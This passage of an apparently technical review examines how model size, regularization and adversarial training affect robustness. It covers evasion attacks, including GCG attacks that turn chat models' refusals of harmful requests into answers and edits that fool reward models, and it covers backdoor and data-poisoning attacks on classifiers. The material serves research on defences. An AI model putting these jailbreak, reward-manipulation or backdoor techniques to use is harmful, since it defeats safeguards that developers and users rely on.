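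A linear classifier is simple enough to show how training on attacked inputs can produce a model that gives the same answer every time. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, analysed logistic regression in terms of the signed distance *d*(*x*) from an input to the boundary. The score is this distance multiplied by the length of the weight vector, so the loss on an example with label *y* = ±1 is

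$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2\, y\,d(x)}\big)$$

If an attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of ε moves the input straight towards the boundary, or further onto the wrong side, the loss becomes

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2\,(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon)}\big)$$

Weight decay changes the first factor in the exponent by keeping the weights short. The loss is then almost a straight line over the range of the data, so every example influences the boundary, not just the hardest ones. Adversarial training subtracts ε from every distance, which pushes the boundary away from the examples. But if ε is too large for the model class, most examples are on the wrong side of every possible boundary, and making the weights longer increases the loss.

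Nakkiran's task with many weak features makes the result exact. There, an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 lowers any linear classifier's average score in favour of the correct label to at most −0.48‖*w*‖₁. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score:

$$\text{average loss} \;\ge\; \log\!\big(1+e^{\,0.48\,\|w\|_1}\big) \;\ge\; \log 2$$

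The lowest possible adversarial training loss is log 2, which the learner reaches by setting every weight to zero. The resulting classifier ignores its input, even though ordinary training on 10,001 features would give 97.7% clean accuracy. Rounding the features first avoids the problem.

The smallest MNIST networks may have failed in a similar way, but it is less clear that they were too small to represent a robust classifier. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their large MNIST network had learned to threshold the pixels, much like the rounding in Nakkiran's task. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white, so a threshold removes most changes of up to 0.3.

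In principle, two filters are enough to do this. One outputs the amount by which a pixel exceeds 0.3, and the other outputs the amount by which it exceeds 0.7. The difference between them is 0 for every pixel below 0.3 and 0.4 for every pixel above 0.7. The smallest network had two filters in its first layer, and its later layers were large enough to classify ordinary digits. So it may have failed because training didn't find a robust solution that the network could represent. Nakkiran raised this as one of the alternative explanations.

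### Weight decay and adversarial training on the same classifier

Galloway and colleagues tested both methods on logistic regression, using Goodfellow and colleagues' task of telling 3s from 7s, with the attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.25. The one-step attack is the strongest possible in this setting, so the results don't depend on how well the attacker searches.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
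|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' original model | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ₂ weight decay, starting from the difference between an average 3 and an average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| Strong ℓ₂ weight decay, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| Strong ℓ₁ penalty, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | about 4% | 29% |

Regularization made a large difference without changing the model class, which supports Demontis and colleagues. The ℓ₁ penalty worked better than ℓ₂ weight decay at about the same clean error, as expected when the attacker can change every pixel a little.

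Adversarial training worked best, although the model was linear. Galloway and colleagues note that this is at odds with Mądry and colleagues' advice to use a larger network, but the task was easy, with only two digits to distinguish. When Galloway and colleagues raised the attacker's budget in training to 0.5, the linear model failed to learn. A larger model would have failed too, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image uniformly grey, but they attribute the failure to the linear model's limited capacity.

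The low error rate of the adversarially trained model also depended on the kind of attack. When a few well-chosen pixels were set to white, the model did no better than guessing. The original model withstood this attack but failed the one in the table, while the model with ℓ₂ weight decay held up reasonably well against both. An even stronger ℓ₁ penalty lowered the error in the original test to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues still prefer ℓ₂ weight decay, because optimizing a model against one attack may make it more vulnerable to others.

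### How large an attack the model has to withstand

The two main studies also used attacks of very different sizes. Demontis and colleagues found clear benefits from regularization at ℓ₂ budgets of 1 and 2, but none at 5. Mądry and colleagues allowed attackers to change all 784 pixels by 0.3, which moves the image by an ℓ₂ distance of 8.4. Regularization can be enough to resist a small attack, but the robust networks that Mądry and colleagues trained had to withstand much larger total changes.

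The budgets don't convert exactly, because an ℓ₂ attacker can also concentrate the change on a few pixels. The robust MNIST network was tuned closely to the limit of 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply just above that. Against a gradient-based ℓ₂ attack, it initially seemed robust even at a budget of 4.5, possibly because its thresholds hide the gradient from the attacker. Later work used an ℓ₂ attack that didn't need gradients and found the network much more fragile, though still more robust than an ordinarily trained one.

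Galloway and colleagues compared a small network on CIFAR-10 with the wide, adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The small network had four layers and 184,800 parameters, 0.4% as many as the large one. They trained it on ordinary images for 50 passes through the data and then on attacked images for another 200, with weight decay throughout. Weight decay typically raised its accuracy under the multi-step attack by 3 to 6 percentage points when the attack could change each colour value by fewer than 16 levels, so regularization also helped a network that was already learning from attacked images.

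The wide network was more accurate when the attacker could make only small changes to each value, including changes of up to the 8 steps it was trained for. The small network overtook it only when the attacker could change each value by more than 40 steps. This is weak evidence for small models, because the small network's accuracy had already fallen to roughly 15% at 16 steps, and guessing would give 10%.

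The small network looked better than the wide one when changes affected only some of the pixels. After Galloway and colleagues randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values in each image, the small network classified 63.1% of the images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the wide one. But random swapping is not a deliberate attack, and the gap was much smaller under a gradient-based attack on a few pixels. In a test on 100 images, an attacker who could change 1% of the values succeeded in 26.9% of attempts against the small network and 28.4% against the wide one.

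## Do larger vision and language models resist test-time attacks better?

In models with a few million to 14 billion parameters, size alone gives inconsistent protection against an attacker who searches for a model's weaknesses. Larger vision models cope better with ordinary distortions, such as shifted colours or a partly covered object, but these are much easier to withstand than deliberate attacks. Size helps more reliably when developers train a model on attacks, as it did in the smaller networks that Mądry and colleagues studied.

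### Language models without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared two families of language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The Pythia models share a design and a training text of about 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments), so they differ in little besides size. Qwen2.5 is a more capable family, trained on 18 trillion tokens. The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and training it on 20,000 examples of a task. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers had about 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

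Two of the six tasks, detecting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones, were standard. Two used people's judgements of how helpful or harmless a chatbot's answers are. The last two were simple comparisons, such as judging whether the first word of a text is longer than the second.

The attacker could add a short string of tokens to a text but not alter the text itself. The weakest attack tried random tokens. BEAST built up a string piece by piece without using the model's gradients. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box attack, used the gradients to improve ten tokens separately for each text. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not inflate the attack success rate.

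Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded against the smallest model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones seemed more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and the result for helpfulness was unclear.

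Even the smallest Pythia classifier got at least 98% of clean emails right, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the failures on spam. The trend is weaker in Qwen2.5, perhaps partly because its model sizes span only a 28-fold range, compared with about 1,500-fold for Pythia. Howe and colleagues also suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set contributed, since larger models had written much of it.

More computation helped the attacker far more predictably than more parameters helped the defender. Attack success rose smoothly with the computation used, regardless of model size or attack. Larger Pythia models took more steps to fool, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step takes more computation on a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model to test a change, so attacking a larger model always took more total computation.

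The trend was clearer in the chat versions of Qwen2.5, where robustness increased steadily with size. Howe and colleagues sent these models harmful requests and measured how often the GCG attack turned a refusal into an answer. But Qwen2.5's developers had already given the models safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe the larger ones had learned more from it.

### Three sizes of reward model

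Reward models score a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. As far as the researchers know, none of the three had adversarial training.

For each of 100 prompts, the attacker made up to 512 edits to each of three rejected answers and succeeded when an edited answer outscored the preferred one. The edits were simple changes to characters and words, token swaps guided by the model's gradient, or more natural swaps proposed by another language model. In a separate test, Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and counted any rise in its score as a success.

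| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model (3B) was the hardest to fool with edits, and the largest (8B) did about as badly as the smallest. The 8B model was also the most likely to reward an unrelated sentence, though this rarely happened. The ranking may be partly chance, since there was only one model of each size, and the 8B model was built on an earlier release of Meta's Llama than the other two. The results show that a larger reward model isn't necessarily more robust, but they aren't a reason to aim for 3 billion parameters.

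Training made a bigger difference than size. Tamber and colleagues trained a different 3B reward model themselves, and their strongest training against gradient-guided swaps cut the swaps' success rate from 95.3% to 42.0%.

### Distorted images and attacked images

Size seems to bring a much more regular benefit in Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image classifiers and fitted a line that relates the average attack success rate, in percent, to the number of parameters *p*:

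$$\text{attack success} \;=\; 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} p$$

For a model with 25 million parameters, log₁₀ *p* is about 7.40, and the line gives 141.18 − 99.06, or about 42%. For 1.1 billion parameters, it gives 141.18 − 121.06, or about 20%. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the value by 13.4 percentage points. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and is negative beyond that, so it can't describe larger models.

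Some individual models are also far from the line. Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters, had an attack success rate of 16.8%, compared with 30% on the line. The best model, DINOv2-G, has 1.14 billion parameters and a rate of 10.3%, about half the line's value. Both gaps are roughly as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size. The larger models also tended to have more training data, but when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted size and data together, they still attributed 12.5 points to a tenfold increase in size and only 0.5 to a tenfold increase in data.

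The more serious problem is what the average measures. It gives equal weight to six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image
- manipulations with objects from COCO, another image collection
- common corruptions of image quality
- artistic renditions of the objects

Zimmerli and colleagues call these black-box attacks, and a real attacker might well use some of them, for instance to get a banned picture past a filter. But none of them uses the model's gradients to find the most damaging change to a particular image. Goodfellow and colleagues' calculations for linear classifiers showed that a model can withstand random changes and still fail under a chosen change of the same size. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

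In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) ran gradient-based attacks on three smaller DINOv2 models. They used the models as backbones, meaning general-purpose networks whose output other software uses for many tasks. The task here was to find photographs of the same landmark, scored by mean average precision, which is 100% if the system ranks every matching photograph ahead of all the others. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 3 steps out of 255.

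| Parameters | Clean images | Standard multi-step attack | Strongest attack | Strongest attack, with dithering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 84.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 72.0% |
| 86 million | 88.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 82.8% |
| 300 million | 88.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 88.9% |

All three undefended backbones failed almost completely. Zimmerli and colleagues' trend line would put the attack success rate at about 43% for the smallest backbone and 28% for the largest, but the standard attack left both with the same score. The difference in tasks between the two studies is unlikely to explain this discrepancy, because the same attack also cut the smallest backbone's accuracy as an image classifier from 94.9% to zero.

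The test is limited to one model family and a 14-fold range of sizes. The attack was also strong enough to push every score close to the minimum, and a weaker one might have revealed some advantage for the larger models.

The last column shows that size can help dithering, a defence that doesn't retrain the model. Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few levels, three in this case, and passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. This destroys much of the attacker's faint pattern but also makes the image coarser. The largest backbone lost only 0.3 percentage points on clean images after dithering, while the smallest lost 7.3. In these tests, the attacker didn't account for the dithering. When Belousov and colleagues let the attacker anticipate it on the smallest backbone, the score under attack fell from 72.0% to 67.6%.

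### Why extra dimensions may not help

One possible reason is that a larger network also represents more things. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of its internal activations. Networks often represent more features than this space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature changes the reading of others. If feature *i* has direction *vᵢ*, of length 1, and activation *aᵢ*, and *h* is the network's internal state, the reading for feature *j* is

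$$v_j^{\top} h \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^{\top} v_i$$

The sum on the right is interference. It stays small on normal inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that normal inputs never contain.

Suppose, for example, that a network stores four classes in two dimensions, with class 1 pointing right, class 2 up, class 3 left and class 4 down. Evidence for class 3 counts against class 1 because they point in opposite directions. An input has evidence of 1 for class 1, 0.7 for class 2 and nothing for the others, so the network correctly chooses class 1. An attacker then adds 0.35 of evidence for class 3. This lowers the score for class 1 to 0.65, and the network chooses class 2, even though class 1 still has the most evidence and the evidence for class 2 hasn't changed. With four dimensions, each class could have its own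 independent direction, and the attacker could change the answer only by changing which class has the most evidence.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The successful attacks closely matched the directions the theory predicted, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97.

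In this account, vulnerability depends on the number of features relative to the number of dimensions. If a larger model fills its extra dimensions with extra features, that ratio may not fall, and the model may be no more robust. This is an inference from the theory, since the experiments varied how crowded the features were, not the size of the model. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, not that every successful attack depends on it.

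A network may also leave many of its dimensions unused. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 internal dimensions on CIFAR-10 and counted how many were needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's activations. With weak weight decay, 29 dimensions were needed, and with the strongest, only 6. As the number fell, the pattern of interference better predicted how an attack affected the scores of the other classes, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79.

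They suggest that regularization may therefore create vulnerabilities of its own. This is in tension with Demontis and colleagues' finding that regularization made classifiers harder to evade, but doesn't contradict it, because the correlation describes which weakness the attacks exploited, not how often they succeeded.

### What size adds to adversarial training

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on attacked texts. In each round, they used GCG to generate 200 new attacked texts against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved.

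Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more computation that they needed more overall. Training didn't widen the gap in robustness between large and small models, though where large models started out more robust, they kept their lead.

Size helped most clearly when Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that added tokens at the end of a text, then tested them with tokens inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, whatever its size. Size also made no difference when the attacker switched from GCG to the weaker BEAST.

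Research on adversarially trained image models before 2025 also found that larger models were more robust, which is the direction the law of robustness predicts. Howe and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2023 that found this for deeper and wider networks. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with model size and the amount of data. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, however, it levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fooled people. Bartoldson and colleagues suggested that scaling up existing adversarial training methods was very inefficient.

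Suitable training can greatly improve even a small model. Zimmerli and colleagues compared models with people on images behind geometric masks. After they fine-tuned a ResNet50 with 25.6 million parameters on such masks, it was one of the two models closest to human accuracy. Without the fine-tuning, it did poorly even on faint masks. But the improvement didn't carry over to masks in new colours.

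Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show a similar effect. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one such model, LLaVA-v1.5, with different amounts of adversarial training. Under attack, the ordinary version averaged 1.0 across four benchmarks, a version whose image encoder had been adversarially fine-tuned averaged 20.1, and one with adversarial training throughout averaged 61.5.

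McDonald and colleagues also tested whether reasoning for longer before answering makes a model harder to attack. InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model with a 20-billion-parameter language component, gained little robustness from this until they made its image encoder more robust. Extra computation at test time, like extra parameters, seems to help most when the model has already learned to handle attacked inputs.

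### Can defence outpace attack?

An attacker can respond to adversarial training by searching for longer. To see who gains when both sides spend more, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation the attacker needed to succeed on 2% of emails, for Pythia spam filters with different amounts of adversarial training. If *D* is the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* the computation the attack needs, their trend lines have the form

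$$A \;=\; c\,D^{s}$$

where *s* is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic, and *c* sets its height. At every model size they studied, *s* was below 1. The attacker could therefore keep up with a defender who doubled *D* by spending less than twice as much. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

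Howe and colleagues still think that defenders may have the advantage in the long run, because the lines for larger models are higher. Suppose the defender in this example also switched to a larger model for which *c* was ten times as large. The attacker would then need 100 times as much compute, which would match the defender's increase. If *c* rose faster than that, the compute needed for an attack would grow faster than the defender's, even though the slope for any single model remained below 1.

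This projection comes from one task and one family of models, and assumes the lines keep rising with size. The slope was worse for the defender when the attacker used a new method or put the tokens in a different position. *D* covers only adversarial training, so the comparison leaves out the cost of building and running the larger model.

The slopes describe how the attacker's and defender's computation grows, but not which of them needs more to begin with. In one test on spam, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training computation on each email succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. GCG starts afresh on every email, so attacking just ten at that strength would take as much computation as the adversarial training, which the developer does only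 once.

A developer can easily overestimate such a defence by testing it against too limited an attack. Tamber and colleagues trained a search model to resist simple edits, then ran the same search-based attack on it at two sizes. The attack succeeded 9% of the time with up to 128 steps, and 78% of the time with up to 512 steps and more candidates at each step.

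## Do flexible classifiers learn poisoned examples or absorb them?

A flexible classifier can fit poisoned examples without changing its answers on other inputs. This can make it more vulnerable to backdoors, which are meant to stay hidden until a trigger appears, and less vulnerable to availability poisoning, which aims to raise the error on ordinary inputs.

Suppose each input is a single number *x*. Of 1,000 clean examples, half are at 1 with the label + and half are at −1 with the label −. An attacker adds examples at 10 with the label −. A linear learner multiplies *x* by a weight *w* and predicts + if the result is positive. An example's loss is the amount by which *wx* falls below 1 if its label is +, or rises above −1 if its label is −, and the learner chooses the *w* that minimizes the total loss. With 50 poisoned examples, it chooses *w* = 1, which classifies every clean example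 correctly and every poisoned example incorrectly. With 150, it chooses *w* = −0.1, which misclassifies every clean example.

A more flexible learner could answer − below 0, + between 0 and 5, and − above 5. It would fit all the examples, however many the attacker adds, and make no errors on clean inputs. But absorbing the availability attack this way gives the learner a backdoor, because an attacker who can raise an input from 1 to 10 can change the answer from + to −.

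### Learning curves for backdoors

To measure how readily a classifier learns a backdoor, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, gradually increased the weight that training gives to the poisoned examples. For each weight β between 0 and 1, the learner chooses the parameters

$$w^*(\beta) \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

Here *D* is the clean training data, *P* the poisoned examples, Ω a measure of complexity such as the squared length of the weight vector, and λ the strength of regularization. At β = 0 the poisoned examples have no effect on training, and at β = 1 they have the same weight as clean ones. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on new inputs that contain the trigger against β, counting the attacker's label as correct. The faster the curve falls, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor.

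Cinà and colleagues summarize each curve by its slope at β = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\Big|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

A slope near 0 means the classifier hardly begins to learn the backdoor, and a slope near 1 means it learns the backdoor very quickly. For SVMs, logistic regression and similar classifiers, a developer can calculate the slope from the clean model, and so compare many settings without retraining each one on poisoned data.

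The earlier three-point case shows how regularization flattens the curve. The training set again has 1,000 clean examples, and the attacker adds 30 copies of the poisoned point. The second weight *a* is now 45β/λ, capped at 2/3. The loss on a triggered input is 2 − 3*a*, and the backdoor works once *a* exceeds 1/3.

| λ | Slope of the loss at β = 0 | θ | Weight β above which the backdoor works |
|---|---|---|---|
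| 45 | −3 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 90 | −1.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 180 | −0.75 | 0.41 | never |

All three classifiers get every clean input right, but the last one doesn't learn the backdoor. An attacker with more than 40 copies would still succeed against it. The slope measures how fast learning starts, not whether it goes far enough to change an answer, so the slope alone doesn't reveal this limit.

### Settings that learn the task but not the backdoor

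Cinà and colleagues looked for such settings in real classifiers. They trained linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and SVMs with an RBF kernel to separate pairs of classes, such as 7s from 1s or aeroplanes from frogs, using 1,500 training images per pair. In most tests, the attacker altered 10% of the training data. For digits, the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the lower right corner.

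Each class had its own trigger because a single patch can't make a linear model classify 7s as 1s and also 1s as 7s. Adding a patch to a black corner changes a linear model's score by the same amount whatever the rest of the image contains, so it can only push the answer one way. An attacker can easily get around this restriction by using a separate trigger for each class.

The SVM with an RBF kernel had the clearest safe settings, which combined strong regularization with a small γ, the parameter that controls how sharply the boundary can curve. With these settings, the classifiers were accurate on clean images but rarely gave triggered images the attacker's chosen label. More flexible versions learned the backdoor quickly, while their loss on clean images hardly changed even when the attacker supplied a large share of the data.

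Cinà and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about linear classifiers. In one sentence they place the safe settings among weakly regularized classifiers, but they conclude overall that developers should regularize as much as possible and accept a small loss of accuracy. The learning curves support the overall conclusion, because classifiers with a smaller λ learned the backdoor faster. But elsewhere they label SVMs with a smaller λ as less complex, the reverse of what λ means in their formula. They may have confused λ with *C*, a common SVM setting that works in the opposite direction. The result for the RBF kernel is therefore more reliable than the one for linear models.

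Two observations help explain why regularization works. Linear classifiers' weight vectors grew longer as they learned the backdoor, and strong regularization discourages this growth. Manoj and Blum's theorem on capped weights relies on the same effect. SVMs with a large γ and weak regularization were already flexible enough to learn the backdoor without becoming more complex. Cinà and colleagues also identified the seven training images that most influenced a classifier's prediction for a test image. Many of the seven contained the trigger for complex classifiers, but not for simpler ones.

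The safe settings depend on the attack. When Cinà and colleagues enlarged the patch or made the trigger more visible, fewer settings combined high clean accuracy with low backdoor success. A developer also needs examples of the trigger to calculate the slope, but won't have the real attacker's trigger in advance. The developer would have to choose the settings using guessed triggers, and those settings might not be safe if the real trigger is stronger.

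### A larger network and longer training

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Poisoned share | Epochs | Network | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | ResNet18 | 41.6% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 10 | ResNet50 | 72.0% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | ResNet18 | 52.6% | 97.4% |
| 5% | 50 | ResNet50 | 80.7% | 98.8% |
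| 15% | 10 | ResNet18 | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| 15% | 10 | ResNet50 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | ResNet18 | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| 15% | 50 | ResNet50 | 95.1% | 98.9% |

With 5% of the data poisoned and ten epochs of training, the larger network was 1.9 percentage points more accurate on clean images, but its backdoor success rate, the share of triggered images on which it gave the attacker's answer, was 30 points higher. Training for 50 epochs instead of ten raised backdoor success by another 9 to 11 points. With 15% poisoned, network size and training length had much less effect on backdoor success, because even the smaller network learned the backdoor well. Choosing a smaller network or stopping early therefore helped most when the attacker controlled little of the data.

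This is decent evidence that the larger network learns backdoors more readily, but the comparison covers only two networks, which differ in design as well as size. The larger one may also have learned better features in pretraining, which could help it recognize both the trigger and the real objects.

The slope predicted these results poorly. After ten epochs, ResNet18 had the same estimated slope, 0.9955, with 5% and 15% poison, yet backdoor success rose from 41.6% to 88.0%. For neural networks, Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope from the change in loss between β = 0 and a small positive value, here 0.01. All the estimates were above 0.99, so the rescaled measure could barely distinguish one network from another.

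### Boosted trees and neural networks on insurance data

Outside image recognition, the effect of complexity is less consistent. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) attacked models that predict the size of health insurance claims and models that detect fraudulent car insurance claims. For each task, they trained a neural network and boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They added invented training records that paired certain values, such as a city, a job and a disease, with a low claim or the label "not fraudulent".

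The health models were easy to attack. Adding one record to 11,123 genuine ones roughly halved the predicted claim for that record. In most cases, the fraud models needed at least 200 copies of a record, added to 12,335 genuine ones, before they classified it as legitimate. None of the attacks noticeably changed the models' performance on ordinary data.

The health models were also more complex than the fraud models, so Kühlem and colleagues tested smaller health models and larger fraud models. A tree gives the same output for every record in a leaf, so trees with more leaves can draw finer distinctions.

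| Task | Model | Versions compared | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims | Neural network | 2,641, 14,371 and 52,291 parameters | No clear difference |
| Health claims | Boosted trees | Up to 10, 25 and 41 leaves per tree | Smaller versions somewhat more robust |
| Car fraud | Neural network | 701, 11,501 and 43,001 parameters | Largest version slightly less robust |
| Car fraud | Boosted trees | Up to 52, 100 and 150 leaves per tree | No notable difference |
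| Car fraud | Boosted trees | Up to 500 leaves, more trees and smaller leaves | Much less robust |

Only the last change made a large difference. Kühlem and colleagues suggest that other settings may have stopped the extra leaves from having an effect in the 100-leaf and 150-leaf versions. The minimum leaf size is a likely one. In those versions, each leaf had to hold at least 170 training records, so 20 copies of a poisoned record shared a leaf with at least 150 others, which diluted their effect. The most complex version allowed leaves of 20 records, so the same copies could have had a leaf to themselves. This explanation is uncertain because Kühlem and colleagues changed several settings at once.

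The contrast between trees and networks is also uncertain. Kühlem and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether removing leaves from a tree simplifies it as much as removing neurons simplifies a network. They also stopped training the networks once performance on separate data no longer improved, which may have hidden the effect of size. The comparison also used each model's prediction for the exact record the attacker had added. This measures how well the model memorizes a repeated record, but a useful backdoor must also work for other customers with the same combination of values.

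### Availability poisoning within one algorithm

Demontis and colleagues compared weakly and strongly regularized classifiers under poisoning as well as evasion. In the poisoning tests, the classifiers again had to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, but they learned from only 500 clean images. The attacker could add up to 125 poisoned images, or 20% of the resulting training set. The attacker knew the learning algorithm and its training data, and repeatedly adjusted each poisoned image to raise the retrained model's loss on a separate set of clean images.

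The weakly regularized version was more vulnerable for all four algorithms tested: linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and SVMs with an RBF kernel. The significance levels imply that, with 5% poison, the weakly regularized version had the higher error in at least nine of ten repetitions for each algorithm. Demontis and colleagues found the same pattern in a face-recognition task with 300 training images, although in that task the difference for logistic regression wasn't statistically significant.

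Within a single algorithm, regularization helped against availability poisoning, as it did against backdoors. This fits the earlier argument that weak regularization gives each training point more influence over an SVM's boundary.

Demontis and colleagues also tried the poisoned images on random forests of 100 trees and on neural networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. The forests were quite robust, and so were the networks when the attacker had designed the poison using a strongly regularized linear model, which visibly distorted the images. Demontis and colleagues suggest that flexible classifiers can fit such outliers separately. If so, more freedom can make a linear classifier easier to poison, but the freedom to fit outliers separately lets a forest or network limit the damage, like the flexible learner in the one-number example.

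These tests didn't measure how well random forests or neural networks withstand attacks designed for them. Demontis and colleagues knew of no availability attack on random forests, and they considered designing an efficient one for neural networks an open problem. They found that poison usually transferred best when the substitute was about as complex as the target, whereas strongly regularized substitutes had worked best for evasion. A strongly regularized linear model may therefore be a poor substitute for a network when designing poison. Poison designed on a substitute sometimes did more damage than poison designed with full knowledge of the target, so even the full-knowledge attacks weren't always the strongest possible.

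### Resistant networks or weak attacks?

Lu, Kamath and Yu designed an availability attack for neural networks to find out how much of this resistance came from weak attacks (*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, 2022). Their method treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and anticipates how the developer's training will respond. A separate network generates all the poisoned images together and leaves their labels unchanged. Earlier methods usually optimized one poisoned point at a time, which was so slow that researchers often tested them on small subsets of the data.

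Lu and colleagues used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets and added poison equal to 3% of the training set. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. Back-gradient is an earlier attack that also optimizes the poison. Lu and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding to run on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | Back-gradient | Lu and colleagues' attack |
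|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | not run | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 |

On MNIST, the older optimized attack reduced logistic regression's accuracy by 28 times as much as it reduced the convolutional network's. Under the new attack, the ratio was only 2.5. Most of the network's apparent advantage therefore came from the weakness of the older attack, though the remainder may be real.

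The new attack hurt logistic regression more in percentage points but the convolutional network more in relative terms. Logistic regression's error rate rose by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%, while the network's more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98%. The network was still far more accurate after the attack than logistic regression had been before it, so a developer worried only about this attack would have no reason to choose the linear model.

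On CIFAR-10, the larger network lost more accuracy than the smaller one but remained far more accurate. Greater capacity therefore doesn't reliably reduce the damage from availability poisoning, even when the damage is measured in percentage points.

A stronger attack could raise all these figures. When Lu and colleagues used more computation to optimize the poison, the three-layer network lost 1.71 points on MNIST instead of 1.50. Logistic regression also lost more points to poison designed for the convolutional network (3.22) than to poison designed for logistic regression itself (2.79).

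Flipped labels, by contrast, barely affected the networks even in large numbers. When the attacker added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost at most 0.1 points. A defender who tests a network only against flipped labels could therefore conclude that it is almost immune to poisoning.

Training set size also matters. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks on the task of telling 1s from 7s became less effective as the training set grew, even though the share of poison stayed at 3%. Demontis and colleagues used 500 images, so their results may overstate the damage that the same share of poison would do to a classifier trained on much more data.

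### When enough poison exists

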